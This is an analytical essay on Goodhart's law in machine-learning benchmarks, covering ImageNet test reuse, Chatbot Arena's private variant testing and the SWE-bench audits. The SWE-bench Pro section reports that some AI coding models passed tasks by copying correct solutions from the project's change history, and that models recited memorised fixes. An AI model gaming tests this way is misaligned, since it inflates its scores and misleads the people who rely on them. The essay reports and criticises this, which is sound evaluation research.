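# Goodhart's law in machine learning benchmarks and metric-driven AI research

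## Thomas and Uminsky's argument that AI relies too heavily on metrics

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting a quantity that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded more generally that a pattern economists have observed in the data is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

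The most commonly quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on EU law and recommender systems, gives the usual explanation that people change their behaviour in response to the measure. Once academics know that their livelihood depends on publications and citations, they work towards a strong record of both, and their managers start to judge quality by the numbers.

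Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with what seems to be an earlier discovery of the problem than Goodhart's, and distinguishes the two. Campbell saw that people exploit the metrics used to judge them, while Goodhart saw that an inference about a system can fail when the system's rules change, even if no one is trying to exploit anything. Both problems can arise in machine learning, where the usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

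Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks systems by score. In MNIST, a well-known early example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. Developers may use the training set however they like, but the test set is kept out of training and used only to score the model. This arrangement owes much to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent years funding ambitious work on machine translation and vision without a good way to measure progress. In the late 1980s it began to require concrete problems, public data and scoring on unseen examples.

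A score of this kind measures something quite narrow. If the test set holds n examples, the model's error on it is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mistake. Nobody cares about those n examples for their own sake. They are a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about, and between the score and anything of practical interest there are several further steps.

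The most limited conclusion to draw from a benchmark score is the model's expected error on new examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka say this requires test data that are independent of the model, with enough examples drawn independently from a single distribution. A broader conclusion about an ability, such as recognising images in general, requires that the examples represent the task properly and that other reasonable tests of the same task give similar results. A conclusion about usefulness goes further still. Using the weather forecasting benchmark WeatherBench as an example, Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that policymakers can choose a global forecasting model by its score only if the score reflects the consequences of the decisions they will make with it. A model with a slightly lower average error could still be the worse choice for a coastal city if its few large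 errors occur during storms.

### How a proxy fails under pressure

Competition for higher scores can break this chain in several places. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the possible failures by mechanism. They imagine a "regulator" who wants to maximise a goal G but cannot observe it, and so keeps only the options whose metric M exceeds a threshold. For benchmarks, the regulator is roughly the research field, the options are candidate models, and the threshold is the best score so far. The benchmarking examples below illustrate the types and are not findings.

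Noise alone can cause regressional failure. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting for high M also selects for lucky errors. If true ability and error vary equally among the candidates and both follow a bell curve, a model that scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points better than average. This happens with benchmarks when a laboratory trains twenty near-identical models and publishes the score of the luckiest. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both can be right, because the correction moves every score towards the average but doesn't change the models' order if their scores are equally noisy. The top scorer is then still the best choice, even though its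 score is too high.

In extremal failure, selection pushes M into a region where its old relationship to G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can bear. Similarly, scores on a mathematics test can track ability well among weak models, while the last few points among strong models depend on questions with wrong answer keys. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise because it doesn't show up in the earlier data.

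Causal failure occurs when someone intervenes on the metric, or on something connected with it, without advancing the goal. When a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, their marks rise but become a worse measure of what they know. Similarly, a machine learning developer can raise a model's score by training it on the format of multiple-choice questions, without adding to its knowledge.

In the adversarial type, a second party has its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A company that sells access to its model acts like the cobra breeders if it trains the model on the test questions because a high rank brings customers. Only this last type requires anyone's interests to diverge from the field's, so the other three could still affect a community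 of entirely honest researchers.

### The argument from how models learn

Manheim and Garrabrant add that how much all these effects matter depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy, and that AI applies a great deal. The data scientist Rachel Thomas based an argument on a similar idea in her 2019 blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. She and the mathematician David Uminsky expanded it into a preprint, and the journal *Patterns* published a later version in 2022.

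In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) base their argument on two textbook definitions. Under the first, a program learns if its performance at some tasks, "as measured by P", improves with experience, so learning requires a measure P. Under the second, training a neural network means finding parameters θ that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ). Because training consists in pursuing a measure, someone who trains a neural network cannot choose whether to have a target, as a central bank can when it decides how to use an indicator. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that AI heightens any risks that come with optimising metrics.

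This shows that AI is exposed to Goodhart's law, but not that any particular measure has failed. Thomas and Uminsky turn to cases for that. The cost function also differs from the benchmark. Training reduces the cost function on the training set, while a benchmark score comes from different examples and often uses a different metric. Machine learning researchers have long known that a model's results on its training data overstate how well it performs on new data, which is why they use a separate test set. The test set can be seen as the field's routine precaution against Goodhart's law.

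The precaution works as long as nobody uses the test score to guide their choices, but in practice nearly everyone does. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" under which a new method is accepted largely because it beats the best previous result. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt recalls that statistics prescribed locking the test set in a vault, whereas practitioners put it on the internet for anyone to use. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. So a benchmark does become a target, but this happens because people compare scores and keep the best performers, and it has little to do with how training is defined. How much harm results is an empirical question. Hardt thinks that the ranking of models has carried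 over well to new data, though their scores have not.

### Three cases from systems in use

Thomas and Uminsky draw four principles from their cases:

- Any metric is only a proxy for what people care about.
- People can game metrics, and will.
- Metrics tend to overemphasise short-term concerns.
- Many online metrics come from highly addictive environments.

Their main illustration of the first principle is a study by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the best predictors of stroke in medical records. Several of the strongest, including accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, made no medical sense. A stroke happens in the brain, but the records showed only that somebody had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given a billing code for stroke. Insurance, time off work, childcare and doctors' biases all influence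 whether that happens. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

The billing code is a good example of a bad proxy, but a less good example of Goodhart's law. It was never a clean record of strokes, so its flaws didn't come from being made a target. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, it belongs with metrics that have causes other than the goal, and optimising such a metric makes an existing error worse. A benchmark can have the same defect when it is released, before anybody competes on it.

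The YouTube case fits Goodhart's law more closely. In 2012 Google explained that it treated hours of viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. That is a reasonable guess when viewers choose their own videos, but much less so once an algorithm chooses videos to increase viewing time. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on the system, argued that it came to favour conspiracy theories because viewers who believe all other media are lying stay on YouTube.

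Thomas and Uminsky also use YouTube as an example of gaming, but their evidence for it is thinner. In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected 84,695 videos and counted the channels from which YouTube had recommended each one. A video by the Russian state outlet RT was an extreme outlier, and Chaslot inferred that Russians had become good at manipulating the algorithm. The count shows that the algorithm favoured the video but not how that came about, and the video had drawn only about 55,000 views.

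Of the three examples, automated essay grading, which at least 22 American states were using by 2020, most resembles a benchmark. It has a fixed task, an automatic scoring rule, and test-takers with a reason to study the rule. The software mainly measures sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammatical agreement, which tend to go with good writing when people write in earnest, but computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words also scores well. A study of the software that grades essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, found that students from mainland China received higher marks from the machine than from expert readers, possibly because they had memorised passages in advance. The memorised passages resemble contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data.

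Expert readers exposed the weakness of the essay graders. In the paper's clearest figures, which concern English hospitals in the 2000s, a patient survey similarly exposed a problem that the official numbers hid. The government had set a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were.

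Thomas and Uminsky also describe how some American teachers altered their pupils' test answers after school districts began to judge teachers by test scores. The pupils' next teacher, if honest, then appeared to have made them worse and could lose their job. An AI company that refuses to tune its model to a popular benchmark may be at a similar disadvantage to rivals that do.

All of these cases involve systems or institutions at work in the world, and Thomas and Uminsky hardly apply their argument to research benchmarks. They say only in passing, in the 2020 preprint, that a model's performance on a particular dataset is not enough to cover the complexities of real use. The abstract of the 2022 article mentions recommendation systems, fired teachers and essay graders, but no benchmark. The first two principles apply to benchmarks without much difficulty. The third probably does too, since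 a team can raise a test score in weeks while usefulness may take years to show. The fourth has little to do with a set of test questions. The harm also differs, because YouTube's metric shaped what people watched, whereas a failed benchmark mainly misleads those who rely on it about what a model can do.

### Whether the remedies would help

Thomas and Uminsky would keep metrics, but their preprint recommends using several together, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, above all the people whom a system will affect most. *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) adds external audits of algorithms. Thomas and Uminsky call the framework evidence-based, but the evidence in the preprint mostly concerns the problem rather than the proposed remedies. For instance, they report that the law firm Clifford Chance replaced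 billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, but not what happened afterwards.

Involving the people affected would help most in judging whether a model's abilities make it useful. Thomas remarks that most teachers could have foreseen what would happen when they were judged by test scores, and nurses or lawyers could presumably foresee similar problems with a benchmark presented as covering their work. It is less clear that their involvement would relieve competitive pressure, since a test designed by nurses still becomes a target once companies advertise their scores on it.

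Qualitative accounts can capture problems that nobody thought to measure but that a person may notice by watching users or reading a model's answers. Thomas and Uminsky point to model cards, documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, assumptions and limits. Such accounts are hard to compare across models, however, and the developer usually writes them, which is an argument for the outside audits proposed in the 2022 version of their paper. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and proposes continuous scrutiny of the benchmarks themselves and the bodies that run them, partly because so little evaluation takes place after a model's release.

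Using a slate of metrics is the remedy that AI research has come closest to adopting. The reasoning is that several measures are harder to game at once than one, and Manheim agrees that combining imperfect measures can at least mitigate some of the trouble. He also suggests keeping the metric secret, or choosing it only afterwards, though this makes evaluation less fair and transparent. Since the late 2010s, researchers have bundled many tasks into suites such as GLUE, for language, and VTAB, for vision. But a suite usually produces a single ranking, most often from a simple average, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that averaging may ruin a model's ranking if it does badly on any one task, however well it does on the others.

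Hardt's more fundamental objection is that a ranking that combines many tasks resembles an election in which each task casts a vote, and voting theorists have shown that every method of combining rankings has defects. He argues that the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive the overall ranking becomes to changes that should not matter. On some widely used suites, for instance, the leading models can swap places when weaker ones join the ranking.

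Adding models to a leaderboard can change the order of those already on it. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's ranks on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Two weak models then enter. They come third and fourth on the first two tasks, but both finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging raw scores would avoid this problem, but it arbitrarily gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

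This is an objection to combining the slate of metrics into a single score, which Thomas and Uminsky had already advised against. They do not, however, discuss the drawbacks of keeping the results separate. Each company can advertise the test on which it wins, and a hospital or ministry that has to pick one model must decide for itself how much each result should count.

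## ImageNet and Chatbot Arena: what competition does to a leaderboard

Researchers who score many models on the same test set will eventually find one that does well by luck. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, compares this to testing jelly beans of different colours for a link with acne. With enough colours, one will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The size of the danger depends on how researchers use the scores. Suppose they fix k models in advance and score them all on n test examples. For a single model, the chance that the measured error misses the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that any of the k models misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

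ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ).

Because k appears only inside a logarithm, scoring many models does little harm. Most papers that use ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s, test on a set of 50,000 images. With n = 50,000, k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that all 10,000 scores lie within about 1 percentage point of their true values.

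But researchers usually build on whatever has scored best so far. If each model may depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows like √(k/n), or about 45 points for the same numbers.

An extreme example shows how such errors arise. Suppose someone submits 10,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 50,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sets score slightly above 50% by luck. The guesser keeps those, reverses every answer in the others, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers score about 64% on this test but would score only about 50% on new questions. This is adaptive overfitting, in which repeatedly choosing models by their results on the same test set produces gains that do not carry over to new data. Researchers who keep adjusting a model's settings and retain whatever raises the score could produce a milder version without meaning to.

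### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had competed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years. To check whether this had damaged the benchmarks, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets in the same way as the old ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection behind the original, and two graduate students on the team took the role of the original paid labellers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and hired online workers to check them using the original instructions.

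Every model tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

This looks like Goodhart's law at work, but the pattern across models counts against that reading. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: chance in the choice of new images, adaptive overfitting to the old ones, and any systematic difference between the two sets. With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point either way. Nobody can separate the other two parts by looking at a single model. Across many models, however, adaptive overfitting should be worst in the most recent ones, whose designers had built on years of results from the same test set. Part of their lead over older models should then disappear on new images. Instead, the lead grew. In percentages, the best-fitting lines were

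- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The ImageNet slope means that a model ten points better on the old images was about eleven points better on the new ones. The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 victory on ImageNet set off the deep learning boom, lost 12.5 points on the new images, while the best model in the study lost 10.7.

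The slopes are somewhat less impressive than they look, because they depend on measuring accuracy in percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of a method that predates deep learning nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The order of the models is the same on either scale, so it is stronger evidence than the slopes.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Both benchmarks relied on people to pick valid pictures from a large pool of candidates, and small differences in how they picked had a large effect on scores. When the team kept only the easiest images in its new ImageNet pool, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. So the original scores were a poor guide to accuracy even on very similar photographs, but competition was probably not the main reason.

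Similarity between models may help explain why so much reuse did so little damage. Suppose two models each classify 80% of images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on 32% of images, and chance would typically separate their scores on 50,000 images by about 0.25 points. If exactly one were right on only 10% of images, the typical gap would be about 0.14 points. Researchers usually develop a new model by modifying an old one, so ten thousand models offer far fewer independent chances of a lucky score than the formula assumes.

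Competitions on the platform Kaggle show a pattern similar to ImageNet's. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred of them. Entrants check their progress against a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the winner. Comparing the public and final rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems presents ImageNot as the most striking evidence that model rankings carry over to new data even though scores do not. Researchers filled this dataset with noisy material from the web and made it as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If years of competition had merely fitted those designs to ImageNet's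 particular photographs, the order should have changed.

Hardt does not expect this stability to extend automatically to language models. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same data, but language models learn from collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. A worse model may therefore outrank a better one because it has seen more material resembling the test. He suggests giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

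### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena, has no fixed test set. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

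Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. Leaving ties aside, it assumes that a model with rating R_A beats one with rating R_B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never met are comparable through shared opponents. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points to winning 51.4%.

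The leading models have very similar scores. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, the top four had 1527, 1520, 1513 and 1511 points, and seventh and tenth place were only two points apart, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. With gaps this small, noise that would hardly matter on ImageNet can determine a model's rank.

### The best of many private tests

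A company can enter an unreleased model in Arena under a codename and see its rating before deciding what to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit covering about two million votes. They counted 27 private models from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. In the same period, they counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

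Private testing can raise a score without improving the model. Suppose a company tests N equally good variants, whose ratings differ only through random noise with standard deviation σ. Although each variant's rating is correct on average, the highest of the N ratings tends to be too high. If the noise is normally distributed, the average excess is σ times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants that maximum is 1.54, so the best of ten scores about 1.5σ too high on average.

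| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best rating | Excess in points if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants but in direct proportion to the noise, so it depends heavily on the number of votes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimates that picking the best of 27 variants adds 45 points in a sample with a median of 163 votes per model. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model launches on Arena, he projects only 10 points, which implies a σ of about 5.

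Singh and colleagues suggest larger effects, but their simulation is a weak basis for estimating the size. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena's operators replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The operators put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to what Messing's projection implies.

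The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the live site. The copies received 1052 and 1069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is a fair defence of the ratings, since Arena had correctly reported their uncertainty. But a company that can publish the higher score and drop the lower one still gains from the noise. In the November 2026 standings, eight more points would have put the second-placed model first.

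The operators add that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a variant finishes testing with 3,000 votes and a rating eight points too high, another 3,000 votes after release should roughly halve the error, because those votes played no part in selecting the variant. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benefit disappears if the public rating uses only votes cast after release.

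### Whether choosing a better variant is a bias

Real variants are rarely equally good, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best model "is a good thing". The same calculation partly supports this argument. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 5²), or about 15.8, and the top-scoring variant leads the average by about 24 points. Noise accounts for a tenth of this lead, because 5² is a tenth of 15² + 5². The other 22 points or so are real, so Arena's voters would still prefer that model however many votes they cast.

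Those 22 points don't bias a choice between released models. But they can mislead someone who wants to know which company builds better models, because a company with 27 attempts enters its best variant against the typical variant of a company with one. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that the company with the weaker set of models can therefore rank higher.

Arena measures which answers its visitors prefer, so a company that repeatedly selects variants for that preference may get a model that is more pleasing without being more capable. The Llama 4 release in April 2025 showed that a company would build a model for this purpose. Meta had entered a version with "Experimental" in its name that differed from the one it offered for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize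 for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its match-ups for public review and added the downloadable version to the site. More votes would not have solved this problem, since the rating may have been accurate for the model Meta entered.

Companies can also train on Arena's data. When a visitor's prompt goes to a company's model, the company may get to keep it, so companies collect more data if they have more models on the site or their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. The prompts are also less fresh than Arena's design suggests. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025.

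To see how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, and another AI model judged the answers. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with a 30% share and 49.9% with a 70% share. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the copies scored 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with a 30% share and 65.9% with a 70% share.

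Arena objected that little can be concluded about the live leaderboard from ArenaHard, a fixed test without human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two. But as Goodhart's law warns, a correlation found among models that weren't trained to raise their scores may not hold once models are. The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the gains were superficial, since practice at answering chat prompts might improve a model's conversation without adding to its academic knowledge. The experiment shows that a company can make large gains on Arena-style prompts with little effort, but it is unclear how much of those gains would carry over to human votes or to work outside Arena.

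### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in match-ups, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older prompts, but the mix of prompts changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. When the researchers simulated four models and retired one halfway through, the order of the whole group changed.

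Arena has acted on several of these criticisms. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it improved its weighting of votes in July 2025 so that frequently shown models count for less, which also widened the published margins of error. In September 2025 it began marking privately tested models' scores as "preliminary" until they receive enough votes after release. In its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena also promises a public list of retired models. A company that offers a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ.

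The policy still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw those they do not want. Singh and colleagues had called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither, and only the capacity of its system limits the number of variants. It also continues to share conversations from private tests with the companies concerned. Arena uses the "preliminary" label to warn readers about selection, but the policy does not commit it to discarding the votes from testing. It did something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month.

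Arena also has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena sells detailed performance analyses to AI laboratories and other businesses, and that these sales had brought its annualised revenue to $100 million by June 2026. None of the studies discussed here shows Arena altering a ranking for a customer, but stricter limits on private testing would mainly affect the laboratories that do the most of it.

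Even with fresh votes, a company can gain an advantage by publicly entering several near-identical models, since each one gets its own chance of a lucky rating. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that one extra copy could raise some models by seven places or more. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues also find in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that companies can raise a model's rank by adding irrelevant models or by using strategic votes and prompts.

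Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models, and that no model score higher than one its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies and ranks copy A first. If A scores 1500 and B scores 1510, B's score is lowered to 1500. The company's best result is then always A's score, so the second copy brings almost no advantage. The method works less well when companies do not know which of their models is better, or have a reason to misreport it. One proposed variant therefore ignores a company's ranking wherever there are enough votes to tell its models apart.

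## SWE-bench: the rise and withdrawal of a coding benchmark

Arena's ratings depend on what its visitors like. Code seems to allow a more objective measure, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, applies this idea to real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task starts from an "issue", a report of a bug or missing feature, that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue.

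*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model solves a task only if its change passes every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

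The developers who made the original fix usually wrote the tests to check their own change, so a test may depend on details missing from the issue. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove such cases, with three judging each task independently. They looked for tests that were too specific, descriptions that were too vague, and tests that could fail because of the computer's setup. That August, OpenAI released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified, whose scores soon became standard in announcements of new models.

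### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

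In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task is to make a diagram-drawing tool use type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once, and the resulting task describes one of them but tests for all three. The last seven had other problems.

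If no model can solve the 82 flawed tasks and the other 418 are sound, a model can fairly score at most 418/500, or about 84%. The best model was then within three points of that maximum.

The ceiling is less firm than it looks, because models sometimes pass tasks that they should fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. If the top-scoring model had also passed 31 of the flawed tasks, it would have solved only about 374 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%. That would have left room to improve on the sound tasks, but the overall score would have been a poor guide to which models were solving them.

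For example, the tests for one of the 31 tasks require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model therefore had information from after the fix, which the task was supposed to withhold. It had not necessarily memorised the benchmark, because a programmer who follows Django might also know about the parameter.

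To look for contamination more directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fix, another model checked that it had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini recited both for one task when GPT-5 had told it only the task's identifier. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training. But OpenAI published examples without counting the tasks affected, so it is hard to say how many points contamination added to the models' scores.

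### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended using SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, until a better benchmark was available. The same kind of questioning had revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-bench Pro. But within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026 OpenAI retracted the recommendation. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it ran an automated filter over the benchmark, which flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then examined these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Human engineers, five per task, separately judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

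Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a description that called for one space where the hidden test expected two. But OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The earlier audit was unlikely to find these because it looked only at tasks that a model kept failing.

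The top score of 80.3% itself suggests that something was wrong. It means 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was weak tests. Even if the model passed all of those, it passed at least 36 others in which the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what those tests required or already known it.

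The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's change history. After the firm replaced it with a different test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from the benchmark's withdrawal, though an outside firm had reached a similar verdict first.

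### Which faults Goodhart's law explains

Goodhart's law helps explain why the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified came to matter, but not why they exist, since they were there at release, before anyone had competed on the benchmark. When the best model solved 40% of the tasks, it failed 300, and the 82 flawed tasks made up at most about a quarter of those. When the best model solved 80.9%, it failed only about 95, and flawed tasks could account for most of them. This is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

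Contamination can also happen without competition. Companies train models on public code to teach them to program, and SWE-bench took its tasks from widely used public projects, so models would have learned many of the fixes even if nobody had published a score. Competition can make the problem worse. People post and discuss a popular benchmark's tasks, which puts more copies online, and a company that carefully filters them out of its training data can expect a lower score. Deliberately training on the answers would clearly be gaming, but OpenAI's questioning of the models cannot show whether a company did so deliberately or by accident.

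Goodhart's law most directly predicts optimisation for the score, in which a developer tunes a model to this type of task without necessarily seeing any answers. The two audits offer less evidence of this than of any other fault. A rise of 57 points in eight months is consistent with heavy tuning, but coding models were also improving quickly. A good test would be to collect new tasks by the same method, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, and see whether the newest models lose part of their lead, but neither audit did this. Copying from a project's history also raises the score without any gain in programming skill, but it is unclear whether developers encouraged it or the models came across the answers by themselves.

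Hardt proposes giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them, which would address this kind of tuning. Suppose model A has trained on thousands of GitHub issues and scores 70%, while model B has trained on few and scores 60%. A tester then trains both on the same large collection of issues, none of them from the test. If B catches up, A's lead came from its earlier training, but if A stays ahead, the lead probably reflects something more general.

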